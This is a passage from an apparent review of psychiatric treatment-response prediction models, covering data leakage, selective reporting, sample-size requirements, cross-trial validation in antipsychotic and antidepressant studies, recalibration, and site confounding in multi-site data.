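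*A leakage-controlled multi-compartment benchmark of fluid biomarkers for predicting mild cognitive impairment* reports a smaller inflation from the same mistake, which raised a dementia result from 0.737 to 0.773. An October 2026 review, *Multimodal Machine Learning Approaches to Detect Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder (ADHD)*, found that researchers still frequently selected features on the full dataset and that most studies had fewer than 100 participants.

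### The best of 20 useless models

Scores can be too high even without leakage. Suppose 20 teams each build a model with no skill and test it properly on 50 new patients, half of whom responded. Every model has a true accuracy of 50%, but the results will vary by chance, with a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5/50), or about 7.1 percentage points. The highest of 20 independent results that follow a bell curve is on average 1.87 standard errors above the mean, so the best reported accuracy will average about 50 + 1.87 × 7.1, or 63%.

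There is an 88% chance that at least one of the 20 models will reach 60% accuracy. There is nearly an even chance that at least one will reach 64%, which is statistically significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test that ignores the other 19 models. If only the team behind that model publishes, readers see one properly tested model with a significant result.

The problem shrinks as the tests get larger:

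| Patients in each test | Standard error of one result | Expected best of 20 useless models |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 11 points | 71% |
| 50 | 7 points | 63% |
| 100 | 5 points | 59% |
| 500 | 2 points | 54% |

A single team that tries 20 algorithms and reports the best has the same problem, though usually a milder one. Its models use the same patients and often make the same mistakes, so the team has fewer than 20 independent chances to score well by chance alone.

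Selective publication can make reported accuracy fall as studies grow, even if each team tests only one model and all the models are equally good. With 50 test patients, accuracy has to reach 64% to be significant. With 500, about 54% is enough. If journals mostly publish significant results, small studies will be published mostly when their accuracy is high, while large ones can also report modest accuracy.

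Published studies show this same fall in accuracy as samples grow. Vabalas and colleagues collected 55 studies that used machine learning to identify autism and found a correlation of −0.70 between reported accuracy and the logarithm of sample size, so sample size accounted for about half of the variation in accuracy. Luck and leakage may not fully explain this, because larger studies also tend to include more varied patients, who may be harder to classify.

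### How noisy a small test is

Varoquaux (2017), in *Cross-validation failure*, measured the noise directly. He simulated two groups that a simple classifier could tell apart with 75% accuracy, cross-validated the classifier on samples of different sizes, and then checked each one on 10,000 new cases. Combining this with results from real brain scans, he arrived at these rough error margins:

| Sample size | Margin of error in cross-validated accuracy |
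|---|---|
| 30 | ±15 points |
| 100 | ±10 points |
| 300 | ±6 points |
| 1,000 | ±3 points |

The margins exclude the highest 5% and lowest 5% of results, so with 100 people, cross-validation has about a 5% chance of overstating accuracy by ten percentage points or more. The 642 brain-imaging studies he collected had a median sample of 89 people.

Part of this error is unavoidable, because scoring 100 predictions is like tossing a biased coin 100 times, which gives a margin of about seven points. Training the model and correlations between observations add the rest. Researchers often calculate error bars from the spread of results across cross-validation folds, but this understates the error because the models share most of their training data and their results aren't independent. In Varoquaux's simulations, these error bars were at best about 70% as wide as they should have been. *Validating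 the Validation* (2019) adapted the simulation to the AUC and again found error bars that were too narrow.

Varoquaux also showed how much trying many analyses can inflate accuracy. He took brain scans of one person looking at faces and places, and scrambled the labels so that no method should have done better than 50%. He then ran almost 50 standard analyses, varying choices such as the classifier and the amount of smoothing. With all 12 scanning sessions, they scored between 44% and 52%. With only four sessions, the best scored 71%. A researcher who tried them all and reported only the best could have published 71% accuracy from data with no signal.

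In *Systematic misestimation of machine learning performance in neuroimaging studies of depression*, Flint, Cearns and colleagues (2021) repeated the exercise with real brain scans from 934 patients with depression and 934 healthy people. The task was diagnosis, not predicting treatment response, but the statistics of testing are the same. On the full dataset, their model was 61% accurate. The choice of algorithm does not explain this low figure, because 49 teams had competed on a slightly larger version of the dataset and reached only 60 to 65%. Earlier small studies had reported 80% or more.

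Flint and colleagues then simulated the research literature by drawing 1,000 random samples of each size from four to 150 people and cross-validating a new model on each sample. With 20 people, accuracy ranged from 10% to 95%. With 100, it ranged from 35% to 81%. Underestimates were as common as overestimates, so the average of all these studies would not have been too high. The inflation comes when researchers and journals leave out the low results.

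The researchers varied the training and test samples separately to find the source of the noise. Models trained on only 20 people but tested on 300 never exceeded 69% accuracy. When one model was trained on 1,254 people and tested on random groups of 20, accuracy again reached as high as 95%, and it was at least 70% in 30% of the groups. Small test sets were therefore the main cause of the very high scores, and a large training set does not prevent them.

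EMJ's *AI Predicts Antidepressant Treatment Response with 97% Accuracy* describes a 2026 model that used EEGs from 27 patients to predict response to SSRIs, the most common class of antidepressant. The independent test had only five patients. A model that is right 60% of the time would get all five right about 8% of the time, so even a perfect result would be weak evidence of high accuracy.

The reported accuracy of 96.83% is also odd, because with 27 patients, one error gives 96.3% and no errors give 100%. So the figure must be an average over repeated tests or a percentage of something other than patients, perhaps the 12-second segments the researchers cut the recordings into. If segments from the same patient were in both the training and test data, the model could have scored well by recognising the patient.

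### How many patients a model needs

The old rule of ten events per candidate predictor came from simulations in the 1990s that were mostly about estimating the effects of individual predictors, and less about accurate predictions. Later researchers proposed anything from five to 50. Riley and colleagues argue that no single number can be right, because the requirement also depends on how common the outcome is and how predictable it is. They replace the rule with four requirements for a yes-or-no outcome:

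- The sample should give the overall outcome rate to within five percentage points. For a rate of 50%, this takes 385 patients.
- The predicted probabilities should be wrong by no more than 0.05 on average. With ten candidate predictors and an outcome rate of 30%, this takes 461 patients.
- The coefficients should need no more than 10% shrinkage.
- The model's apparent fit should be no more than 0.05 better than its expected fit in new patients, on a scale from 0 to 1.

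Researchers calculate a sample size for each and use the largest. The shrinkage requirement is usually the most demanding. Its formula is

*n* = *P* / [(*S* − 1) ln(1 − *R*²/*S*)]

where *P* is the number of candidate coefficients, *S* is 0.9 for 10% shrinkage, and *R*² is the expected strength of prediction on a scale called Cox–Snell. With 20 candidates and an *R*² of 0.1, the answer is 1,698 patients.

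The five antipsychotic trials that Chekroud used, for example, included 1,511 patients and 125 candidate variables. If 40% of patients respond and the model achieves 15% of the highest possible *R*², or about 0.11, ordinary regression with one coefficient per variable would need about 9,500 patients. Under the old rule, 3,125 would have been enough. With the same assumptions, 1,511 patients are enough for about 20 candidate variables.

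The new method sometimes requires fewer events per candidate than the old rule. For a model of pre-eclampsia, a pregnancy complication that affects about 5% of women, Riley and colleagues calculate a minimum of 8.75, slightly below the old threshold. In psychiatry, where the median was about four, most models would meet neither standard. Meehan and colleagues found that only 19 of 228 studies mentioned considering sample size.

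These numbers are minimums for regression. Flexible methods such as random forests and neural networks consider many more combinations of predictors, and Riley and colleagues cite evidence that these methods can need more than ten times as many events per predictor. It is less clear how many patients the lasso and elastic net need.

The formulas also aim for adequate performance on average, so an unlucky sample of the recommended size can still produce a poor model. *Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction Models* (Shamsutdinova, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter target, such as requiring 80% of models built on samples of that size to perform adequately. The paper's software simulates many datasets, builds a model on each, and searches for the smallest size that meets the target. The accuracy of the result depends on how realistic the simulated data are,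 so researchers ideally base them on a pilot sample.

Flint and colleagues' models stopped improving after about 30 training patients, but the study measured how often a simple model gave the right yes-or-no answer, and the best achievable accuracy was not very high. This doesn't conflict with Riley's requirements, which are for the reliable probabilities a recommender needs to compare drugs. When Vabalas and colleagues simulated data with a real signal, accuracy kept rising until the sample reached about 700.

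Researchers also disagree about how to use a limited sample. Flint and colleagues want large, separate test sets. Riley and colleagues advise against splitting the data because it wastes patients who could have improved the model. For a single small dataset, Riley's advice seems better. Setting aside 20 of 100 patients gives a worse model and a test too noisy to be useful, whereas nested cross-validation uses all 100 for both training and testing. Even so, 84 of the 233 internally validated models in Meehan's review relied on a random split. Flint's advice makes more sense when the test patients come from elsewhere, and Flint and colleagues suggest that researchers share their models so that other teams can test them on their own patients.

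### What careful methods cannot fix

Overfitting, leakage and selective reporting can make a published accuracy too high. Removing them corrects the estimate, but only for patients like those in the dataset. Shamsutdinova and colleagues explicitly assume this similarity in their mathematics, treating the development patients and future patients as random draws from the same population.

Nested cross-validation and larger samples from the same source still depend on this assumption. Kapoor and Narayanan treat failure in a different population as a separate problem from leakage, although the two can be hard to tell apart. They cite models that detected pneumonia on X-rays from one hospital but did not generalize to another because the hospitals produced their images in subtly different ways.

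Psychiatric trials use different equipment and raters, recruit patients at different stages of illness, and compare different drugs. A model's accuracy could therefore fall from 65% in one trial to 50% in the next, even if both figures were estimated correctly.

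## Tests in independent clinical trials

Researchers can use finished psychiatric trials to measure how much accuracy a model loses when it is applied to a different trial. In *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models*, Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues (2024) built models on each of five antipsychotic drug trials and ran them, unchanged, on patients from the other four. Chekroud's 2018 paper appears to be an earlier analysis of the same trials.

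### Five antipsychotic trials

The drug company Janssen paid for all five trials, and outsiders can obtain the records through the Yale Open Data Access Project. Between 2004 and 2009, the trials enrolled 1,962 people with schizophrenia, aged 12 to 81, at 194 sites on four continents, and randomly assigned them to an antipsychotic or placebo. Chekroud and colleagues analysed the 1,513 who had PANSS scores both at the start and after four weeks. They picked these trials because the methods were so alike, with the same diagnosis, the same rating scale and similar baseline data. The patients and their results differed much more:

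| Trial | Patients analysed | PANSS score fell by at least 25% | Remission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults in a first episode | 321 | 82% | 47% |
| Adults with chronic illness, trial 1 | 430 | 48% | 30% |
| Adults with chronic illness, trial 2 | 481 | 55% | 32% |
| Older adults | 99 | 32% | 24% |
| Teenagers | 182 | 26% | 32% |

The main outcome was remission at week four. More teenagers met the threshold for remission than improved by 25%, probably because some started close to that threshold.

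The models had 217 predictors to draw on. These included age and sex, psychiatric history, symptom ratings, movement side effects, blood and urine tests, and the treatment each patient received. They also included interaction terms, which let a predictor count differently for patients on the drug and patients on placebo. Chekroud and colleagues used the elastic net, tried 400 combinations of its two settings, and kept the one that did best in cross-validation. They then measured balanced accuracy in four ways:

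| Test | Mean balanced accuracy | Range | Significantly above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the patients used to build the model | 72% | 66–77% | 5 of 5 |
| Cross-validation within one trial | 60% | 56–67% | 3 of 5 |
| Built on one trial, tested on another | 54% | 48–61% | 3 of 20 |
| Built on four trials, tested on the fifth | 54% | 50–58% | 2 of 5 |

Accuracy fell by 18 percentage points between the top row and the bottom two. It fell by 12 points in cross-validation, when the test patients still came from the same trial, so overfitting accounts for about two-thirds of the total. It fell by another six when the test patients came from a different trial.

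The six-point loss matters more than the 12-point loss from overfitting, because those 12 points never reflected real predictive ability. In cross-validation, the models were ten points better than guessing, and testing them on a different trial removed six of those ten points. As the example of 1,000 patients showed, a model with 54% accuracy would probably not change what a clinician prescribes.

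The split between the two causes is approximate. Chekroud and colleagues chose the best of 400 settings using the same cross-validation that gave the 60%, so that figure is probably a little too high, and some of the last six points may also be due to overfitting. The error is unlikely to be large, because in simulations by Vabalas and colleagues, tuning a model without nested cross-validation added little to its estimated accuracy.

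Leave-one-trial-out validation tests each model on one trial after developing it on all the others pooled. Average accuracy stayed at 54%, although there were two reasons to expect better results than in the one-to-one tests. Pooling quadrupled the average number of development patients, from about 300 to about 1,200, which should reduce overfitting. It also exposed the model to patients at different stages of illness, so it could learn which patterns held across trials.

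Pooling more data could still help. Under the same assumptions as the earlier calculation for these trials, ordinary regression with 217 candidate predictors would need about 17,000 patients by Riley's formula. The elastic net may need fewer, but 1,200 is still a small sample for so many variables.

Chekroud and colleagues found the same pattern with three other outcomes and with random forests, which overfitted even more. Badly placed cut-offs between a "yes" and a "no" can't be the whole explanation, because one of those outcomes, the percentage change in PANSS score, needs no cut-off. Balanced accuracy does depend on one, and a cut-off that suits a trial where 47% of patients remit may be wrong for one where 24% do.

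The models averaged 54% on other trials, so the paper's abstract is slightly too strong in saying that they did "no better than chance". PsychiatryOnline's *Many AI-Guided Psychosis Prediction Tools Not Much Better Than Chance* (2024) overstates the result more, reporting that the models failed to break 50%. Some of the tests were also too small to detect a modest effect. Only 24 of the older adults remitted, so the margin of error for balanced accuracy in that trial is about 11 points either way. A model with a true accuracy of 58% would usually have failed to reach significance there.

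### Why the models did not transfer

Chekroud and colleagues offer three explanations. One is that the patients were too different, because the diagnosis of schizophrenia covers people at very different stages of illness. If this were the main cause, models should transfer better between similar trials. The three successful pairs did all come from the three adult trials that excluded the older group, but they did not consistently succeed with other definitions of the outcome. Those three trials were also the largest, so the pairs may have succeeded mostly because the models had more data and the tests had more power, rather than because the patients were similar.

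Another explanation is that the trials did not collect the right information. The models had no data on social circumstances, which had helped to predict outcomes in an earlier study of first-episode psychosis, or on how symptoms changed from week to week. This could well explain why accuracy was only 60% within a trial. It is a weaker explanation for the further fall to 54% across trials, because a missing predictor lowers accuracy in both cases. It could explain the fall only if the missing factor varied between trials, for example if patients in one trial had much more family support.

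Their remaining explanation is that outcomes depend on context. Trials differ in how they recruit, whom they exclude and how they treat people, and these features are the same for everyone in a trial. A model built on one trial therefore can't learn how they affect outcomes. A model built on four trials has only four versions of each feature to learn from, which is hardly enough. This explanation fits the failure of pooling better than the other two. Chekroud and colleagues point out, however, that large companies ran all these trials to similar standards, and that ordinary clinics would vary more.

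The data can't show how much each explanation contributes. Sample size probably matters more than the paper suggests, at least as a reason for the low accuracy everywhere. The trials had between 0.1 and 0.7 remissions per candidate predictor, far below even the median of four that Meehan and colleagues found in published models.

These trials have other limits. They are at least 17 years old, and four weeks is a short time to judge an antipsychotic. The analysis also leaves out the 449 patients, nearly a quarter, who lacked the necessary scores. Many of them had presumably left the trial early, an outcome clinicians would also like to predict. A model of one-year outcomes in today's patients might do better or worse.

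The finding is more credible because it goes against its lead author's interests. Chekroud co-founded Spring Health, a company that uses prediction tools to match patients with treatments, and told PsychiatryOnline that he wants such models to succeed. He compared small prediction studies to phase 1 drug trials, whose promising results are often not confirmed in later trials. He was also doubtful about adding brain scans and genetic tests because they are expensive and hard to collect from enough people.

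### Two antidepressant trials

Results in depression have been better. In *Generalizability of Treatment Outcome Prediction Across Antidepressant Treatment Trials in Depression*, Zhukovsky, Trivedi and colleagues (2025) used the elastic net on two trials with brain scans. These were CAN-BIND-1, in which Canadian patients took the SSRI escitalopram, and EMBARC, the American trial of sertraline, another SSRI. In EMBARC, patients took either sertraline or placebo for eight weeks, and those who had not responded to placebo then took sertraline for another eight (*Multimodal Predictors of Treatment Response in Major Depressive Disorder*).

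Zhukovsky and colleagues had data on 363 patients, 138 from CAN-BIND-1 and 225 from EMBARC. Of the EMBARC patients, 110 took sertraline from the start and 115 took placebo. Sixty of the placebo patients later switched to sertraline and had usable data. The researchers defined response as a fall of at least 50% in the HAM-D score. Because CAN-BIND-1 had used the MADRS, they converted its scores to HAM-D scores with a published table.

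The simplest model used six clinical variables: age, sex, employment, body mass index, severity of depression and loss of pleasure. The most successful baseline model added 360 measures of how closely activity in the dorsal anterior cingulate, a region involved in regulating emotion, tracked activity elsewhere in the cortex. Other versions used the change in depression score over the first two weeks. The table gives the AUC of four of the models. The first three results columns are for models built on CAN-BIND-1, and the last is for models built on EMBARC's original sertraline group.

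| Predictors | EMBARC, sertraline from the start | EMBARC, sertraline after placebo | EMBARC, placebo | CAN-BIND-1, escitalopram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical, before treatment | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Clinical and cingulate, before treatment | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Clinical, with change by week two | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Clinical and cingulate, with change by week two | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.59 |

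Zhukovsky and colleagues describe this as substantial generalizability. The baseline figures they emphasise, 0.62 to 0.67, come from the best of five baseline models. Three weaker ones used connectivity across the whole cortex, connectivity of a neighbouring part of the cingulate, or cortical thickness. Across all five, the average AUC for patients who took an SSRI in the other trial was 0.58.

The researchers compared ten models, each in up to six test settings, and did not correct their significance tests for the number of models. They had expected the anterior cingulate to help, and earlier research supported this, but they had not registered the analysis in advance.

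Another problem with the cingulate model's AUC of 0.66 on CAN-BIND-1 is data leakage. The test patients' outcomes helped to select the predictors, because the researchers chose the exact cingulate region partly from the CAN-BIND-1 results and limited the models built on EMBARC to brain measures that had already proved useful in CAN-BIND-1. They acknowledge in the paper's supplement that this selection is circular. The results for models built on CAN-BIND-1 and tested on EMBARC, 0.62 and 0.67, don't have this flaw, but they are imprecise. With 110 test patients, an AUC of 0.62 has a margin of error of about 0.10.

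The evidence that the scan adds anything is also mixed. Adding the cingulate measures to the baseline clinical model significantly improved its predictions for the 60 patients who switched to sertraline. The improvement was smaller and not significant for the 110 who took sertraline from the start. Once the model included week-two scores, the scan made no significant difference, and on CAN-BIND-1 it lowered the AUC from 0.66 to 0.59. Two weeks of symptom ratings, which cost almost nothing, did at least as well as an MRI scan.

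Early improvement predicted outcomes on placebo about as well as on sertraline. The clinical model with week-two scores, built only on patients taking escitalopram, had an AUC of 0.71 in the placebo group and 0.68 in the original sertraline group. It may therefore be identifying patients who are recovering, whether or not the drug is helping them.

Zhukovsky and colleagues also predicted the size of the change in depression score, using a different kind of regression. The correlation between predicted and actual change was 0.31 to 0.39 when both groups took an SSRI, and about 0.2 for placebo. The SSRI predictions therefore explained roughly 10 to 15% of the variation between patients.

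Models tested within a single trial haven't done much better than these modest figures. *Prediction of depression treatment outcome from multimodal data* reports 210 analyses of CAN-BIND-1 that combined clinical, imaging and blood measures, all with nested cross-validation. The best model using only baseline data had a balanced accuracy of 62%, and the best with week-two data reached 66%. Depression models may lose little accuracy in a new trial partly because their accuracy is already low in the original one.

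### Sertraline patients within one trial

Poirot and colleagues used the word "external" for a much easier test in their study of EMBARC. According to HealthDay's *AI Can Predict Response to Early Sertraline for Chronic Major Depression*, the study included 229 patients and combined MRI with clinical data from before treatment and one week into it. In cross-validation, the balanced accuracy was 68% and the AUC was 0.73.

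Poirot and colleagues also applied the model to the placebo group, where the figures fell to 62% and 0.66. In the patients who later switched from placebo to sertraline, performance was not significantly lower than in the original sertraline group. The test is informative because the model was built without these patients' data. But they came from the same four centres, met the same entry rules and were scanned on the same machines, so the test can't show how the model would perform in another trial.

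Poirot and colleagues registered their methods in advance and limited the predictors to ones with earlier support, precautions that many teams skip. Their model is hard to test further because CAN-BIND-1 did not include its most useful scan, which measures blood flow in the brain, and the researchers knew of no other trial with the same measurements at the same times. Needing such unusual data also makes a model hard to use.

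### From STAR*D to CAN-BIND-1

Part of *Replication of machine learning methods to predict treatment outcome* repeated the method that Nie and colleagues had used on STAR*D to predict which patients would fail to remit on two successive treatments. It showed that another group could get similar results from the same trial. However, the replication used new models, so it did not test the model that Nie and colleagues had built.

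The replication team then built further models on STAR*D and tested them on CAN-BIND-1, which made this part an external validation. The trials used different questionnaires for some measures, so the team kept only the 100 predictors recorded in both, including symptoms at week two. The drugs were closely related because STAR*D patients began with citalopram and CAN-BIND-1 patients began with escitalopram, its active component.

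Nunez, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Correction*, replaced most of the numbers in the original 2021 paper. The corrected analysis includes only patients whose starting QIDS score was above 5, the cut-off for remission. The original accepted any starting score, so it may have included people who already met the definition of remission and whose outcomes were easy to predict. The AUC for remission in CAN-BIND-1 fell from 0.79 to 0.83 in the original to 0.76 to 0.78 in the correction, depending on the algorithm. The corrected AUC for response is 0.64 to 0.69.

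The corrected paper also reports that random forests with the same 100 predictors predicted response with an AUC of 0.73 in cross-validation and 0.68 in the new trial. For remission, the AUC was 0.77 in both. The new-trial figures come from 178 patients, only 32 of whom remitted, so they could easily be off by 0.10.

The researchers were somewhat surprised by the gap between response and remission. A likely reason is that mildly ill patients need only a small improvement to remit, so a model given the scores at the start and at week two can rank patients fairly well on remission even if it captures nothing about how they respond to the drug. Response is defined as a percentage drop from the starting score, so these scores help much less in predicting it.

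Nie and colleagues had also tested their approach on a second trial, using only 22 shared predictors. *Replication of machine learning methods to predict treatment outcome with antidepressant medications* gives their balanced accuracy as 64 to 67% in that trial and 64 to 71% in STAR*D, which is also a small loss. But some of the favourable studies used the same data. Zhukovsky and the replication team both used CAN-BIND-1, and Zhukovsky and Poirot both used EMBARC. Together, these studies provide less independent support than the same number of studies on separate trials would.

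### Predicting how depressed someone is now

The most impressive transfer to new patients came from an easier task, estimating the severity of depressive symptoms. In *Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models in Mental Health*, Richter, Emden and colleagues (2024) tested whether any model could do this across many settings. They started with 76 variables from 366 inpatients in research studies at one German hospital and picked the five most useful: neuroticism, extraversion, general functioning, bodily complaints and emotional abuse in childhood. They then used the five-variable model to estimate severity in nine other samples, including ordinary inpatients, psychotherapy outpatients and members of the public.

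The correlation between estimated and actual severity was 0.60 across the nine samples, slightly higher than the 0.57 from cross-validating the full 76-variable model. It ranged from 0.48 in the general population, where only two of the five variables were available, to 0.73 in ordinary inpatients at the original hospital. The later journal version, also titled *Generalizability of clinical prediction models in mental health*, has 3,021 participants and the same range.

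This shows that differences between hospitals don't necessarily ruin a model. But the model estimated how depressed people were at about the same time as they answered the other questions, and those questions partly measure depression too. A rating of general functioning takes symptoms into account, depression often causes bodily complaints, and questionnaires on neuroticism ask about low mood. A treatment-response model can't rely on this overlap, because it has to predict a later change that depends partly on the treatment.

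Richter and colleagues also compared the model's estimates with severity after treatment in five of the samples. The correlation fell to 0.50 overall, and to 0.20 in one group of outpatients who had long courses of psychotherapy. Even the correlation of 0.50 does not show that the model predicts response, because people who are more depressed before treatment tend to be more depressed afterwards. A model can therefore rank final scores correctly without predicting who will improve.

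Richter and colleagues convert their correlations into accuracies "for illustration", turning 0.60 into 80% and 0.50 into 75%. These figures aren't comparable with the accuracies of other models. If the scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.60 places about 70% of people on the correct side of the median, and 0.50 places about 67%. A correlation, like an AUC, also doesn't measure calibration. Richter and colleagues warn against treating the model as ready for clinical decisions.

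### Lithium and other recent tests

Lithium would be a useful drug to test these models on, because some people with bipolar disorder do very well on it and others get little but side effects. But the 2026 review of bipolar disorder lists no test comparable to the five antipsychotic trials.

*Artificial Intelligence and Bipolar Disorder*, a review, says that models combining genetic risk scores with clinical factors appeared effective at identifying people likely to respond to lithium. An international consortium on lithium genetics built such models with 692 patients from ten sites and set aside another 342 for testing. Its best linear model explained 5.1% of the variation in response, which may be useful to biologists but is far too little to guide a prescription.

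Much larger samples don't guarantee a better result. *Predicting maintenance lithium response for bipolar disorder from electronic health records* (Hayes, Ben Abdesslem and colleagues, 2024) used British general practice records, including those of 19,106 people prescribed lithium. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Bipolar Disorder*, the models could not distinguish people who responded to lithium from those who responded to olanzapine, an antipsychotic.

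Unlike Chekroud's models, the psychosis models in *Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications* also worked on other groups of patients. Together with the depression results, this shows that treatment-response models can sometimes transfer.

### What the more successful models had in common

The models that stayed accurate in another trial tended to have few predictors for their sample size, be tested on patients similar to those they were trained on, or use early symptom scores. The table shows the number of outcome events per candidate predictor, counting the rarer outcome, and the accuracy in another trial. The accuracy figures for the antipsychotic models are balanced accuracies and the rest are AUCs, so the last column can't be used to rank the models.

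| Model | Events per candidate predictor | Week-two symptoms | Result in another trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chekroud and colleagues, built on one trial | 0.1–0.7 | No | 54% |
| Chekroud and colleagues, built on four trials | About 2 | No | 54% |
| Zhukovsky and colleagues, clinical | 10 | No | 0.58 |
| Zhukovsky and colleagues, clinical and cingulate | 0.2 | No | 0.62–0.67 |
| Nunez and colleagues, response | 13 | Yes | 0.64–0.69 |
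| Nunez and colleagues, remission | 9 | Yes | 0.76–0.78 |

The two rows from Zhukovsky and colleagues are for models built on CAN-BIND-1. The model with six clinical variables transferred but didn't predict very well. A short list of predictors protects against overfitting, but it can't add information the predictors lack. The STAR*D models worked with 100 predictors because STAR*D had thousands of patients. The cingulate model is the exception, with 366 candidate predictors and only 60 responders in CAN-BIND-1. Either the brain measure is a strong one or the result is partly luck, and testing the model in a third trial would help tell which.

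Models probably transfer better between trials with similar patients. CAN-BIND-1 and EMBARC both recruited working-age adults whose depression had not resisted treatment, gave them SSRIs, and measured the outcome after about eight weeks. Zhukovsky and colleagues suggest that these similarities explain why their models did better than the schizophrenia models. But the two trials of chronic schizophrenia were also alike, and models did not transfer reliably between them. A recommender would also have to work for patients who don't resemble trial volunteers.

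Early symptom change has the strongest support, because Zhukovsky and colleagues compared models with and without it on the same patients. Adding it to the clinical variables raised the AUC by 0.07 to 0.15 in every SSRI group from the other trial. Some of this gain is almost automatic, since a patient who has improved by 30% at week two is already more than halfway to a 50% response. The model could still help a clinician decide at week two whether to continue the treatment.

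No study has varied these three features separately, and the schizophrenia and depression studies also differ in the illness, the drugs and the length of treatment. Data from the five antipsychotic trials could help separate the features' effects. Chekroud and colleagues have published their code, and other researchers can request the same records. They could rerun the analysis with ten well-chosen predictors, then add the PANSS scores from the first week or two, if the trials recorded them, and see whether the result rises above 54%.

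## Multi-site studies: how clinics, scanners and patient mix change a model's accuracy

One explanation Chekroud and colleagues gave for their antipsychotic models' failure was that outcomes depend on context. Context could mean the patients, the staff, the equipment or the outcome rate, and the remedy depends on which of these has changed. Multi-site studies can help separate these factors because researchers can develop a model at some sites and test it at others.

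### How a new clinic can differ

Let *x* stand for what the model knows about a patient and *y* for the outcome. A treatment-response model estimates P(*y*|*x*), the chance of response among patients with those features. At a new clinic, three things can change:

- The mix of patients, P(*x*). A model built in a specialist clinic might move to general practice, where depression is milder. If the model is also right about mild depression, its probabilities stay correct and need no repair. If its developers had no mildly ill patients, only new data can show whether it is right about them.
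- The outcome rate, P(*y*). Suppose 48% of patients respond to lithium at one centre and 11% at another, but responders have the same features at both centres, and so do non-responders. A model built at the first centre will give probabilities that are too high at the second. Recalibration, which adjusts the probabilities without rebuilding the model, can repair this.
- The link between features and outcome, P(*y*|*x*). Unemployment might predict a poor outcome at a clinic that offers no help with finding work, and predict nothing at a clinic that does. The model then gives unemployment the wrong weight, and researchers need new data with outcomes to estimate the right one.

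A change in the outcome rate also alters P(*y*|*x*), the probability of an outcome given a patient's characteristics, but it multiplies every patient's odds by the same factor, so a single correction is enough. Real clinics usually differ in several ways at once. Staff can spot a different mix of patients before treating anyone, but they need local outcomes to detect a change in the outcome rate or in the link between patient characteristics and outcomes.

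### When a 90% prediction should be 40%

Two of the antipsychotic trials show how much the outcome rate can matter. Among adults in a first episode, 264 patients improved by at least 25% and 57 did not, a rate of 82% and odds of 4.63. Among teenagers, 47 improved and 135 did not, a rate of 26% and odds of 0.35. The adults' odds of improving were therefore 13.3 times the teenagers' odds.

Suppose a model calibrated on the adults gives a teenager a 90% chance of improving, and the trials differ only in their base rates. The corrected chance is:

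1. A probability of 90% is odds of 0.90/0.10, or 9.
2. Dividing by 13.3 gives odds of 0.68.
3. Odds of 0.68 are a probability of 0.68/1.68, or about 40%.

The same correction turns a 50% prediction into 7%. Any teenager whose uncorrected prediction is below 93% is more likely than not to miss the threshold. In logistic regression, the correction only requires subtracting 2.59, the natural logarithm of 13.3, from the model's constant term.

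If the predictions are also too extreme or too timid, researchers can estimate a slope as well, using

log odds (new) = *a* + *b* × log odds (old)

This form of recalibration needs only two numbers, *a* and *b*. But neither version changes the order of the patients as long as *b* is positive, so recalibration cannot raise the AUC, and a model that ranks patients badly at a new clinic will still do so afterwards.

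Recalibration also requires local outcome data. If the true response rate is 26%, a clinic needs about 300 patients to estimate it to within five percentage points. With 50 patients, the margin of error is 12 points. These two trials also almost certainly differed in more than their base rates, since one recruited adults and the other teenagers.

### Why the AUC can fall when the model is right

Suppose a clinic has 300 patients. A model gives 100 of them a 20% chance of response, 100 a 50% chance and 100 an 80% chance, and these probabilities are exactly right. The AUC is 0.77, counting ties as half. A second clinic refers its mildest and most severe cases elsewhere, so its three groups have chances of 40%, 50% and 60%. The model's probabilities are again exactly right, but the AUC is only 0.59.

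A model's probabilities can be equally accurate at two clinics, yet its AUC can be lower at the second because the patients there are more alike and so harder to rank. A lower AUC at a new site therefore doesn't prove that the link between features and outcome has changed, and researchers should check calibration too.

Patient mix may have affected accuracy in a study of US veterans. *Development of a model to predict antidepressant treatment response for depression* (Puac-Polanco, Ziobrowski and colleagues, 2022) reports an AUC of 0.66 in patients with at least moderate depression and 0.60 in those with mild depression. The test sample had 198 patients, of whom only about 60 would have had mild depression, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

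The study also shows how much a sample can differ from the population it is meant to represent. Puac-Polanco and colleagues wrote to 55,106 veterans, and fewer than 8% completed the first assessment. The final analysis covered 660 people who had received a drug without a referral for psychotherapy and had completed the follow-up. The researchers weighted these patients to match the wider group on recorded characteristics, but weighting cannot correct for unrecorded traits, such as the willingness to answer questions for 45 minutes. Because the researchers tested the model on a random 30% of the same sample, the test could not detect any resulting error.

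### How a model can learn the site instead of the illness

Suppose two hospitals each contribute 100 brain scans. At the first, 80 scans come from people with depression and 20 from healthy people. At the second, the numbers are reversed. A model that detects only which scanner was used can label everyone at the first hospital as depressed and everyone at the second as healthy, and reach a balanced accuracy of 80%. Ordinary cross-validation won't expose the problem, because both hospitals are in the training data and the test data. At a third hospital, the model's balanced accuracy would fall to 50%.

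In *Impact of Leakage on Data Harmonization in Machine Learning Pipelines*, Nieto, Eickhoff and colleagues (2024) tested machine learning models on simulated brain measurements from eight sites. In four of the simulated datasets, the measurements were related to the outcome only through site differences. A random forest still reached a balanced accuracy of 75 to 83% on these datasets, about as high as on those with a real signal.

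A well-known example comes from outside psychiatry. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network on X-rays from two hospital systems. About a third of the X-rays at one showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% at the other. The AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from these two systems and 0.815 on X-rays from a third. A network could identify which of the first two systems an X-ray came from more than 99.9% of the time. Ranking the X-rays from those two systems only by where they came from gave an AUC of 0.861.

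Zech and colleagues then made one system's pneumonia rate ten times the other's. Performance improved on X-rays from those two systems, but not on those from the third. This is strong evidence that the network was using the hospital as a shortcut for predicting pneumonia.

A model trained on treatment-response data can take the same shortcut when response rates differ between sites. A lenient rater may record larger improvements than a strict one. A specialist clinic may mostly see patients who have already not improved on several drugs, so any feature that identifies the clinic also predicts a poor outcome.

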